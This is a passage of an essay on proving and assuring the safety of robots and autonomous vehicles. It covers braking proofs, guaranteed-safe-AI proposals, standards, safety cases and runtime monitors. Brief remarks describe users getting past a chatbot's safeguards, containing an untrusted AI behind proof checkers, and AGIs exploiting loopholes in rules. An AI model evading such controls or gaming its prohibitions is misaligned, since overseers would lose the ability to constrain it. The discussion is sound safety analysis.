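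Fisher told Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that the agent should be as small as possible, because people can read a long list of high-level rules but it is hard to verify with proof methods. Where another design might need 100,000 nodes in a network, he hoped an agent would need only 1,000 rules, or even 100. Luckcuck similarly recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions, and neural networks for jobs such as recognising objects, where nobody can write the rules down. Fisher also wanted to verify requirements that involve time and chance, such as an 80 per cent probability that a robot replies within 30 seconds. At the time, his group could verify agents or probabilities, but not both together.

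### Proof about software and motion together

A verified agent may correctly choose to stop and still leave the vehicle too little room to do so. To rule that out, engineers need a proof that also covers the vehicle's motion. The yard vehicle is a hybrid system because its software makes decisions at separate moments and the vehicle moves continuously between them. Fisher saw his work as complementing hybrid-system methods by adding detail about the separate decisions.

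Platzer designed differential dynamic logic for such systems. It extends dynamic logic, an older logic for reasoning about ordinary programs, with differential equations, which describe how quantities such as position and speed change over time. A description of a machine in this logic looks like a short program that can set a value, test a condition, choose between alternatives, follow the differential equations for some time, and repeat. KeYmaera, a computer program that Platzer's group built, helps engineers construct proofs in this logic and checks each step.

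Let x be the yard vehicle's position and m the position of a stationary obstacle, so the free distance is m − x. The software may always choose to brake at b. It may accelerate, at up to A, only if the free distance is at least some value S. The vehicle then moves for at most ε seconds, the control interval, before the software decides again. This cycle can repeat any number of times.

The word "may" lets the controller choose when to accelerate, except where the model forbids it, so the same proof covers a controller that saves fuel and one that saves time. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses the same freedom to cover a wide range of designs for automated cars with a single theorem.

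Nobody can check infinitely many cycles one at a time, so the proof uses a loop invariant. This is a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every cycle, and guarantees the requirement. A suitable one here is

v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

which means that the vehicle can still stop before the obstacle if it brakes now. It guarantees the requirement because v² is never negative and b is positive, so m − x can't be negative either. It has to be true at the start by assumption, since no controller can save a vehicle that is already too close to stop.

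It also stays true while the vehicle brakes. As the vehicle moves forward at speed v, the right-hand side shrinks at a rate of 2bv. The speed falls at a rate of b, so v² also shrinks at 2bv. The gap between the two sides therefore never changes, and the proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion. This technique, called a differential invariant, also works when a solution would be hard or impossible to write down. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses it in a braking proof with an unknown quantity that varies from place to place. The proof requires only a limit on how much the quantity can change per metre, so that an upper bound on it can rise at least as fast as the quantity does.

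Acceleration is the harder case, and it determines S. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates at A for the whole interval ε. It covers εv + Aε²/2 metres in that time and ends at a speed of v + Aε. From that speed, it needs another (v + Aε)²/2b metres to stop. The free distance must cover both:

S = εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b

Multiplying out the square gives v²/2b + Aεv/b + A²ε²/2b. The last two terms are A/b times εv + Aε²/2, so everything except v²/2b can be collected into one product:

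S = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed. The product is the extra distance needed if the vehicle accelerates for one more interval, which includes the ground it covers in that time and the added braking distance from its higher speed. A shorter interval or gentler acceleration needs less room, so a distance that is enough in the worst case is enough in those cases too.

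Suppose the port buys a faster model with better brakes. It drives at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), brakes at 5 metres per second squared and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Its software makes a decision every tenth of a second. Braking alone takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. The product is 1.4 × (0.01 + 1), or about 1.41 metres. The vehicle may therefore accelerate only if it has at least 11.41 metres of free distance.

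### A threshold that passes its tests

An engineer in a hurry might skip the formula, try a few distances in a simulator, and program the vehicle to brake whenever it has less than 11.5 metres free. In every test where the vehicle reaches that threshold at 10 metres per second, it stops with at least 9 centimetres to spare. The port then raises the speed limit to 12 metres per second. Braking alone now takes 14.4 metres, so a vehicle that starts to brake 11.5 metres from a parked truck hits it at about 19 kilometres an hour, or about 24 if it accelerates for one last interval before braking. The safe threshold at this speed is 16.1 metres. According to the formula, 11.5 metres stops being enough at 10.04 metres per second, less than half a per cent above the tested speed.

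Platzer came across a case like this at the start of his doctoral work. He told Muehlhauser that someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System, a standard for keeping trains apart. Whoever built it had chosen critical values, including the point at which a train starts to brake, more or less at random, based on how they performed in a few simulations. When the train's speed was raised slightly, the chosen braking point led to a collision. Platzer said this showed him a practical need for the logic he was developing.

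*European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) extends the problem to trains. In the most advanced version of that control system, a radio controller beside the track gives each train permission to travel up to a certain point, and extends the permission as the track ahead clears. Platzer and Quesel modelled this from the official specification and found that collisions were possible, because the specification didn't state how the braking point must depend on speed, braking force and reaction time. They derived the missing condition, which is the formula for the yard vehicle with v²/2b replaced by (v² − d²)/2b, because a train may pass the end of its permission at some low speed d.

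They also proved that the condition is exact, meaning that for any smaller braking distance there is a specific case in which a train breaks its limit. Tests can't show this, because a vehicle that passes a thousand of them may have ten metres to spare in the next case or be ten centimetres short.

Platzer and Quesel showed that trains can't collide if each stays within its own permission and no two permissions overlap, so they had to prove only that a single train and its radio controller always respect the permission. They also proved that trains can still get anywhere on the track, provided the controller can safely grant the permissions. This second proof was needed because a system in which no train ever left the station would also count as safe. They allowed for wind and friction by letting the real acceleration differ from the intended one by a bounded amount, and they checked a more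 realistic speed controller of the kind that trains use.

The story is slightly weaker evidence against testing than it sounds. The collision happened in a model rather than on a railway, and a competent tester would have tried higher speeds, knowing that braking distance grows with the square of speed. The rest of the formula is better evidence. Platzer and Quesel remark that the full condition isn't obvious from the model and that they could explain it only after finding it. A tester who remembered v²/2b but forgot the second term would still set the threshold 1.4 metres too short at 10 metres per second.

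Engineers have since applied the logic beyond that one railway standard. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists systems that the logic helped to verify, including motorway lane controllers, aircraft collision-avoidance manoeuvres, a lift controller and robotic factories. *Case Study*, a collection of verified train-control work, includes a 2017 proof by Mitsch, Platzer and colleagues for trains with air-pressure brakes, which the simple model of constant braking doesn't describe.

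People in a port move, so the proof for the yard vehicle can't assume that obstacles are stationary. Suppose instead that a worker may walk towards the vehicle at up to 1.6 metres per second. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates for a tenth of a second and then brakes for about two seconds. The worker covers 3.4 metres in that time, which raises the required distance from 11.4 to 14.8 metres. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the vehicle will be standing still if the two touch, because the worker could still walk into it.

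The more possibilities an assumption allows for, the more cautious the verified robot has to be. Postdoctoral researchers in Platzer's group complained that the verified controller for their ground robot was too conservative and avoided narrow doorways. Platzer was baffled at first, then realised that the controller was right to allow for hidden corners, which the unverified robot's designers had overlooked. This behaviour followed from the safety conditions in the proof, without any programmed rule about doorways. The group's industrial partners told him that the controller wasn't too cautious for the conditions in which they meant to use it. They also liked being able to check whether a design would work by changing the values in the formulas, without setting up a new experiment each time. The same caution might be a problem for a delivery robot that had to pass through a hundred narrow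 doorways a day.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and their fifteen co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this approach from single machines to AI systems in general. By "guaranteed safe AI" they mean AI with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification, to the extent that the world model is accurate.

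This is still the conditional form of φ → [α]ψ, but on a far larger scale. The proof about the yard vehicle needed a model of speed, braking and one obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of including too much. For the port, the model would have to include the fuel containers and the harbour. They say the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, which people would ideally decide by collective deliberation. One possible specification is that the system never does anything that might plausibly harm a human, but this requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general, though theoretical proposals exist.

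The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, say one in a million per year. Where neither is available, the definition also accepts an estimate of that limit that approaches the true value with more computing time, though calling this a guarantee stretches the word.

They cite ChatGPT to argue against relying on tests. OpenAI and others evaluated it over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers have good models of the wind, water and weight that a bridge has to withstand, and nobody has a comparable theory of what an impatient truck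 driver will do behind a stopped vehicle.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed until 2026 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to build languages for writing world models and specifications, and then AI systems that would use them. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general AI systems had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and focus on more powerful tools for the general ones. ARIA's page for applicants, *Safeguarded AI*, lists as cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general workflow.

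The programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems, whether purely digital or controlling physical equipment, and its new funding is for cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still names physical and industrial uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists well over a dozen theoretical projects, some finished and some still active, which together are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. ARIA also describes some applied work, in which one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of those chains, and is now testing uses with industrial partners.

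None of this is yet a tool that a robot maker could use. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said the work on world models was still all theory. He expected the dissertation in September and some useful tools at the end of 2027, which he described as on schedule. Programmers had begun to write Kolm, a shared database for checking very large proofs piece by piece while many contributors build them.

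The tools would let people use an AI system without trusting it. Dalrymple compared such a system to uranium, which is dangerous by itself but useful inside a containment vessel. The system would work in a sealed environment and produce something limited, such as software or a small neural network for a single job, together with a proof that it meets its specification. People would remove and use this output only after a separate program had checked the proof. A yard vehicle's controller could in principle come from this process, with the untrusted system doing the hard work of finding both the controller and the proof.

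The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, objected that this seemed only to move his uncertainty from the AI system to the world model. Dalrymple replied that scientific laws are short, even though the designs and proofs that rest on them may be too complicated for anyone to follow. People would need to check only the laws and the other assumptions. Neural networks could still help, because a proposed solution to a physical equation is often much easier to check than to find. The model also wouldn't have to predict everything. It couldn't forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but it might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. This is a good answer for power grids and aircraft parts, but it is less convincing for a port, because much of the danger there comes from people, and no short law describes how they behave.

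By the time of the interview, Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann and shifted his own work to what he calls "Alignment with Awakening", which means training AI systems to be wise and to care about others. One of his reasons was that the original plan assumed governments would agree to make every developer with enough computing power use AI safely. He thinks this is no longer politically realistic, largely because of a report that China had started a huge project to end its dependence on foreign chip-making machines. He also cited the time the research would take, which he had estimated in 2022 at 5 to 10 years. He now thinks that even 2027 is rather late for it to prevent dangerous AI systems from being deployed.

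He has also become more optimistic about AI systems. In *Dialogue*, a written debate, he argued that the most efficient way for a system to become capable is to learn and refine nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and that this makes good behaviour "much much easier than I had thought" to achieve. He now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 5 per cent. His evidence comes largely from his own long conversations with successive models, and he admits that he can't pass this kind of evidence on to anyone else. He still expects some AI systems to go wrong, and he sees a new use for proof in helping the well-behaved ones cooperate against the rest by proving things to one another.

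None of these reasons is a technical objection to proving that a machine is safe, and Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he still thinks the original plan is technically feasible. But he limits it to tasks for which people can reliably check the description of what counts as a hazard. He would also require each task to have a single correct answer, with perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, so that an untrusted system couldn't hide anything in its choice of solution. He estimates that such tasks account for 5 to 12 per cent of the economy. His robotics example is a factory that provably makes protective masks and nothing else.

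## The view that existing practice can be extended

Most of the software in aircraft and telephone exchanges has never been proved correct, yet people rely on it every day. This challenges the view that robots need proof. Hoare (1996), who helped found the study of program proofs, tried to explain this reliability in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* His explanation is still the best historical evidence that conventional practice can be extended further than its critics expect.

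Hoare recalled that in the 1970s it was reasonable to predict that errors would limit the size of programs. Professional programmers left one to ten errors in every thousand lines they delivered, and any of these could in principle have spectacular effects. By 1996, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year. MacKenzie had studied several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors caused only about ten of them, mostly through wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

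Hoare credited methods that other engineers also use, such as design reviews, severe tests and generous safety margins. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Hoare replied that a good test checks the process that made the product. When a factory finds a faulty part, it discards the part and also looks for the cause on the production line. Suppose the port's yard vehicle fails to recognise a crouching mechanic in a test. By Hoare's standard, its engineers should find out why the training data lacked pictures of crouching people and what else it lacks, as well as adding some of those pictures.

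He also explained why fixing bugs one at a time works so well. Some bugs cause trouble immediately, so programmers can fix them, and the rest hardly ever cause trouble because people use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways. If each remaining error would cause trouble only once in 5,000 years, and users find 100 such errors a year, the program must contain about 500,000 of them. Fixing 100 a year for a thousand years would remove only a fifth.

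This arithmetic is less reassuring for robots, because people tolerate the 100 failures a year in Hoare's example only when each one does little harm. Hoare described checking programs that reset suspicious records to safe values, which lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Users of a telephone exchange didn't notice the occasional loss of data, but Hoare wrote that he could hardly recommend the technique for air traffic control, and it wouldn't suit a moving 50-tonne vehicle either.

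Other parts of Hoare's explanation fit robots imperfectly. *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), a blog post that borrows his title, objects that he overlooked the human operators who keep such systems running. If software's reliability depends heavily on operators, its record is weaker evidence about machines that work without them. Learned controllers also strengthen MacKenzie's doubt about how long Hoare's question would stay valid. In the design reviews Hoare described, programmers had to explain to colleagues why their code was correct, and nobody can do that for the millions of numbers in a neural network.

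Still, conventional methods can be very effective on ordinary code. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that inspection, automatic code analysis and systematic testing together remove up to 99 per cent of defects. Hoare also thought that research on proof had helped indirectly by giving programmers better habits and tools, such as automatic checks that a variable stays within its declared limits. He advised specialists in proof to concentrate on the few critical places where tests can miss errors for years, such as code that coordinates tasks running at the same time.

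Even people who want greater use of mathematical proof have allowed that it may not be the best approach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* in about 2015. The survey favours proof overall and recommends verifying safety-critical systems such as driverless cars where possible. But it raises the possibility that software engineering methods and standards are the best way to gain confidence in large, complex AI systems. It adds that even if proof is best in the long run, it may be too expensive when the leading developers need it. In that case, the survey suggests more practical work, such as making programming languages report an error by default when a number grows too large to store.

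Li and colleagues' panel of engineers reached a similar position in 2026. It recommended building confidence from several layers of evidence, including simulation, operating data and monitoring in use, instead of trying to prove perfect performance. This approach needs a way to combine the evidence, a way to find hazards that can arise without any part failing, and standards that fit machines that make decisions.

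### Safety cases

A certifier can check a welding cell against a standard that specifies how to guard its gate. If no detailed standard fits a robot, its maker can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use.

The top claim for the yard vehicle might be that it is safe enough to carry containers between the quay and the storage rows at up to 30 kilometres an hour, as long as there is no ice. Three smaller claims could support this: that the vehicle detects people early enough, that it stops in time once it has detected them, and that the port's staff will notice if the ground or the traffic changes. A proof like Platzer's could support the claim about stopping, and brake tests on wet and oily ground could support the proof's assumption about braking force. The claim about detection would rest mainly on tests.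 A reviewer can challenge any step, for example by asking whether the detection tests included anyone partly hidden by a tarpaulin.

A safety case therefore lets engineers use both proof and testing, but it also limits what they can claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim to a particular robot, software configuration, set of tasks and body of evidence, and it proposes six levels for grading how strong a claim the evidence can support. It warns that components can each pass verification and still be unsafe together because they rest on incompatible assumptions. If, for example, the camera's maker assumed a dry lens and the port washes its vehicles every hour, a careful safety case should expose the mismatch.

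But the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

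Gleirscher and colleagues add that safety cases are laborious to write and hard to keep up to date. That is a serious problem for a maker who releases new software every two weeks. They see formal methods as a remedy because a computer can recheck a formal argument after each change. AI tools that write proofs may also reduce the work of producing such evidence.

### STPA on the yard vehicle

A safety case can address only the hazards that someone has found. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find more of them. In her view, an accident happens when the people and programs controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits.

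Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what. In the port, the dispatch computer gives the vehicle jobs, the vehicle's software commands its brakes and warning lights, and the port's traffic rules govern the truck drivers. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to end it at the wrong moment. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

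Take the accident in which an impatient truck driver passes the stopped yard vehicle and hits a worker. One line of the analysis might read:

- Loss: a worker dies or suffers a serious injury.
- Hazard: a moving truck is too close to a person on foot to stop in time.
- Unsafe control action: the yard vehicle's software gives no warning when it stops for a person whom the drivers behind cannot see.
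- Constraint: whenever the vehicle stops for a person, it must warn the traffic behind until the person is clear.

STPA finds this accident, which a fault tree would miss, by examining what happens when a command is not given. The resulting constraint is precise enough to test. An engineer could also translate it into logic and check it with a model checker such as AJPF, so STPA is equally useful whether or not people want proof.

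The method depends on somebody thinking of the impatient driver. It also doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't show that the port will have fewer than one serious injury per 10 million hours. And each new constraint needs its own analysis, as the safety pole of 1984 showed. For example, drivers who see the warning light fifty times a shift may start to ignore it.

### Standards written for autonomy

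Several standards now address machines that make their own decisions, or the places where they work. None of the four described here requires mathematical proof.

ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard published in 2022, addresses harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned but a function isn't good enough for the situation, as when low sun blinds a working camera. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazardous ones by improving the design or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They must then show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have set. However, they can't be sure the search is complete, because they can't count the hazards they haven't found.

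UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement and now in a third edition from 2023, covers vehicles and similar products that operate without a human driver. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and updates, and includes long lists of prompts to help the writers avoid overlooking hazards. The maker must also arrange an independent assessment and use measurements from service to check whether the case still holds. UL 4600 is voluntary and sets no required number of test miles or numerical pass mark. A maker may offer a proof as evidence. This flexibility suits new technology, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment.

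The current edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, dates from 2025. Its two parts, one for robot makers and one for companies that build robots into working cells, together require a risk assessment, protective measures, tests, and stated levels of reliability for safety functions such as stopping. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, a page on an anonymous website, notes that the new edition incorporates an earlier document on robots that work beside people and replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term makes sense because the same arm may be harmless when holding a sponge and dangerous when holding a knife.

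None of the older standards fully covers a humanoid working in a warehouse. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industry. The yard vehicle may be better covered, since ISO leaves industrial trucks to the driverless-truck standard. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather, who works on robotics at the standards organisation ASTM International, complains more broadly that existing standards were meant for static, isolated machines.

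The proposed replacement is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft takes the conventional approach of addressing all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out loads such as acid and molten metal. A second part is planned on integrating these robots into particular workplaces.

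ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so nobody can comply with it yet. After this stage, at least 75 per cent of the members who vote must approve it, and the final text then goes to another vote (ISO, 2026). Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in mid-2028.

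Extending conventional practice to humanoids may well be possible, but that work is behind the pace of deployment. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and a forecast for 2026 is around 82,000, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, covering subjects from capability tests to ethics (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). Two months before that proposal, the ministry helped launch an initiative that aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units. Research isn't filling the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with much less work on cybersecurity or standards.

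### European law

Standards are usually voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation will impose legal duties from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Makers must consider hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves after its sale. An outside body must assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Neither law requires a mathematical proof. Lawmakers have in effect chosen to extend conventional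 practice, but because of the postponement, no one will know how well this works until after the first deadlines.

### Achiam and Byrnes on borrowing from other fields

The same question is central to a dispute about much more capable machines. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He said that people worried about AI catastrophes had rejected those practices wholesale, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he urged them to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He imagined a document of hundreds of pages that would state, for each area of use, what an AI system should do and how much error was acceptable.

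Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, agrees with more of this than one might expect. He is a physicist who now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can do. He used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to measure, how often, how accurately and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They compared large amounts of test data with these models to find anything the models had left out, rather than just checking whether the sensor passed. The sensor worked the first time, even though nobody could rehearse a flight through the sun's atmosphere.

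Byrnes thinks that these practices are the minimum for AGI, which will also face situations that nobody can rehearse safely. But he doesn't see how anyone could meet that minimum yet. His example is an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because such businesses didn't exist. The AI system would be valuable because it could work out things that its designers hadn't. Byrnes therefore takes Achiam's point as an indictment of OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI without the necessary understanding, rather than as a criticism of people who worry about catastrophe.

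A commenter on the essay, citing Leveson's methods, replies that engineers need to specify only what the system must not do. To protect a device from lightning, for example, they don't have to describe everything it does, only keep it from being outside in a thunderstorm. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably obey "don't break the law." An AGI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, and for one that follows the spirit, the single entry "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a long list.

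His answer is much weaker for the yard vehicle. Its planner makes only a few kinds of choice, so there are few loopholes, and engineers can search for them. They might find that a rule about people "in its lane" lets the vehicle change lanes and pass very close to someone. But even simple prohibitions can conflict. Li and colleagues' panel observed that a car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, and wanted regulators to require a clear order of priority among rules.

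Another commenter suggests making systems highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as getting a language model to resist certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Safer cars solve a large part of the problems that traffic causes, though not all of them. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. It could be 99.99 per cent reliable there and almost useless at high speed in cold rain. This is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. Engineers can predict how a system will behave in new conditions only if they understand it deeply enough. Gradual progress doesn't reassure Byrnes, because he expects the final step from safe tests to millions of AGIs at large in the world to be big anyway.

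A third commenter points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and that these grow as the models become more capable. This is some evidence for Achiam's view, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Byrnes's argument is about systems that act for years without supervision and invent things nobody has thought of.

### How much of this applies to today's robots

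Byrnes's main premise, that nobody knows what the machine is supposed to do, is false for most robots in use. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots at about 5 million, most of them single-purpose machines that repeat tasks such as painting cars. The yard vehicle has a wider job, but its owners can still describe it on a page. Driverless taxis also have a well-defined task, and they have an encouraging safety record without a proof that the whole car is safe. For machines like these, Achiam's advice to write the specification and borrow from other fields is sensible.

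Distribution shift is already a problem for yard vehicles. If a vehicle was tested in summer, its sensors and brakes may perform differently in winter. The port can handle much of this by defining an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work, and parking the vehicles when there is ice. An AGI running a company would have no equivalent safe state. A port could also investigate even a fatal accident and change its vehicles, whereas Byrnes worries about a first failure from which humanity couldn't recover.

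Reliability is harder to carry over from existing practice. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.99 per cent, it still makes one a day. Suppose it works 20 hours a day, one mistake in a thousand causes a serious injury, and society tolerates one such injury per 10 million hours. The robot will make 5 billion movements in those hours, so it can make only one mistake per 5 million movements, a rate 500 times lower than at 99.99 per cent. A commenter on Byrnes's essay who has worked on large cloud-computing systems says that beyond about 99.9 per cent, costs rise faster than reliability, and developers have to give up features that are too complicated to check.

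General-purpose humanoids are closer to the machines Byrnes has in mind. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. Its makers can forbid water above a certain temperature. They can also forbid leaving a frail resident alone in the bath, but then the robot has to judge who is frail and decide what to do if someone falls in the next room. Each new errand brings more prohibitions and more conflicts between them. Customers will want such a robot largely because it can do errands its makers never listed.

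## The view that robots must be limited and guarded while they run

*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) concludes that neither proofs nor tests can cover everything a robot will do if customers ask it to do things its makers never listed. One example is a modest robot that parks cars. Customers could reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would do next. Tests can't cover every circumstance a worldwide fleet will meet, and the whole system has too many possible states to verify formally, so formal verification is limited to components or simplified models of the system.

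Their main example is a delivery vehicle for factory yards, similar to the port's yard vehicle. Such a vehicle could pass tests for collisions and traffic violations and still splash people as it crosses a puddle, startle them by arriving silently, or wear a rut in the grass by following its route too exactly. A vehicle can also pass a test for the wrong reason, such as by driving correctly between two posts after mistaking one of them for something else.

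### From design time to run time

Sifakis and Harel (2023) take the argument further in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. Conventional practice requires a way to detect, contain and recover from each hazard. But one study they cite lists 176 types of hazard for automated vehicles, which form 15,400 possible pairs, not counting larger combinations. That study used STPA, a conventional hazard analysis method, so conventional methods can evidently produce long lists. Sifakis and Harel object that nobody can prepare a separate response to everything on such a list, and that hazards with a clear cause, such as a broken motor, are only a small part of the total.

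Supporters of this view see engineers moving towards runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks a running robot and overrides it before it leaves a safe range. This avoids much of the need to list possible causes of danger in advance, because the monitor checks for a dangerous condition, whatever caused it. For example, a rule that a yard vehicle must always have room to stop applies whether the danger comes from an unforeseen obstacle or a software bug.

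A monitor on each vehicle doesn't make the whole port safe, though. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop together, obey the right-of-way rule and wait for each other forever. They consider formal verification of such whole systems infeasible because the number of vehicles and the ways they interact keep changing, which leaves simulation and testing as the only realistic check. They propose one program that steers simulated vehicles into risky arrangements and another that checks every run against the traffic rules. They reject simply counting accidents per simulated mile, since some miles are much more informative than others.

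Their scheme still uses proof for the trusted parts and for other conventional software, assuming that the learned parts work. But they doubt that autonomous systems will reach the level of confidence expected of aeroplanes, about one failure per billion flight hours, and suggest dividing the work between people and machines instead of aiming for total autonomy. Sifakis (2026) still holds much the same view in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. He writes that AI components alone can't currently guarantee failure rates of around one per 100 million hours, and treats safety as a goal that a robot must monitor and enforce continuously.

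### Limits on where the robot works

The simplest way to guard a robot is to restrict its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to operate. Sifakis and Harel see a large gap between cars that drive themselves within a fenced or mapped area and cars that drive themselves anywhere, because most of the difficulty comes from unreliable perception and unpredictable surroundings. A restricted area reduces both problems. Its owners can also add equipment, such as cameras on a port's cranes to show what is behind the containers. Speed limits are especially effective. A robot whose brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only 2.5 metres from 5 metres per second.

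A limit is useful only if a person or a system detects when the robot has crossed it. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that the robot itself should check whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate. It would carry one model of the conditions in the safety case and another of how its own parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the software can infer a fault and slow the robot down, use other sensors or alert an operator. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect.

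The same method can check the assumptions behind a proof. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, note that engineers who have verified a model can produce a monitor for its assumptions almost as a by-product. A failed assumption doesn't necessarily make the robot unsafe. Suppose a routine stop shows that the yard vehicle brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 5. At a speed of 10 metres per second, the free distance it needs before it may accelerate rises from 11.4 metres to 21.8. If the vehicle slows to about 7 metres per second, 11.4 metres is enough again, and it can keep working.

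### An unproved planner with a proved backup

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems that contain neural networks. In this architecture, a high-performance controller operates the machine, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A simple controller, which engineers can verify, is ready to take over. A monitor switches control between the two.

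On the yard vehicle, the first controller might be a neural network that chooses the route and speed, and the backup might only brake in a straight line. The monitor compares the free distance with the threshold from the braking proof, which is 11.41 metres at 10 metres per second. Above the threshold, the network may do anything within the vehicle's limits for the next tenth of a second, even accelerate, because the backup could still stop in time. Below it, the monitor switches to the backup. The proof therefore protects the vehicle from hitting a stationary obstacle ahead, although nobody has proved anything about the network. Engineers need to verify only the braking rule and the switch, which might be a few dozen lines of code.

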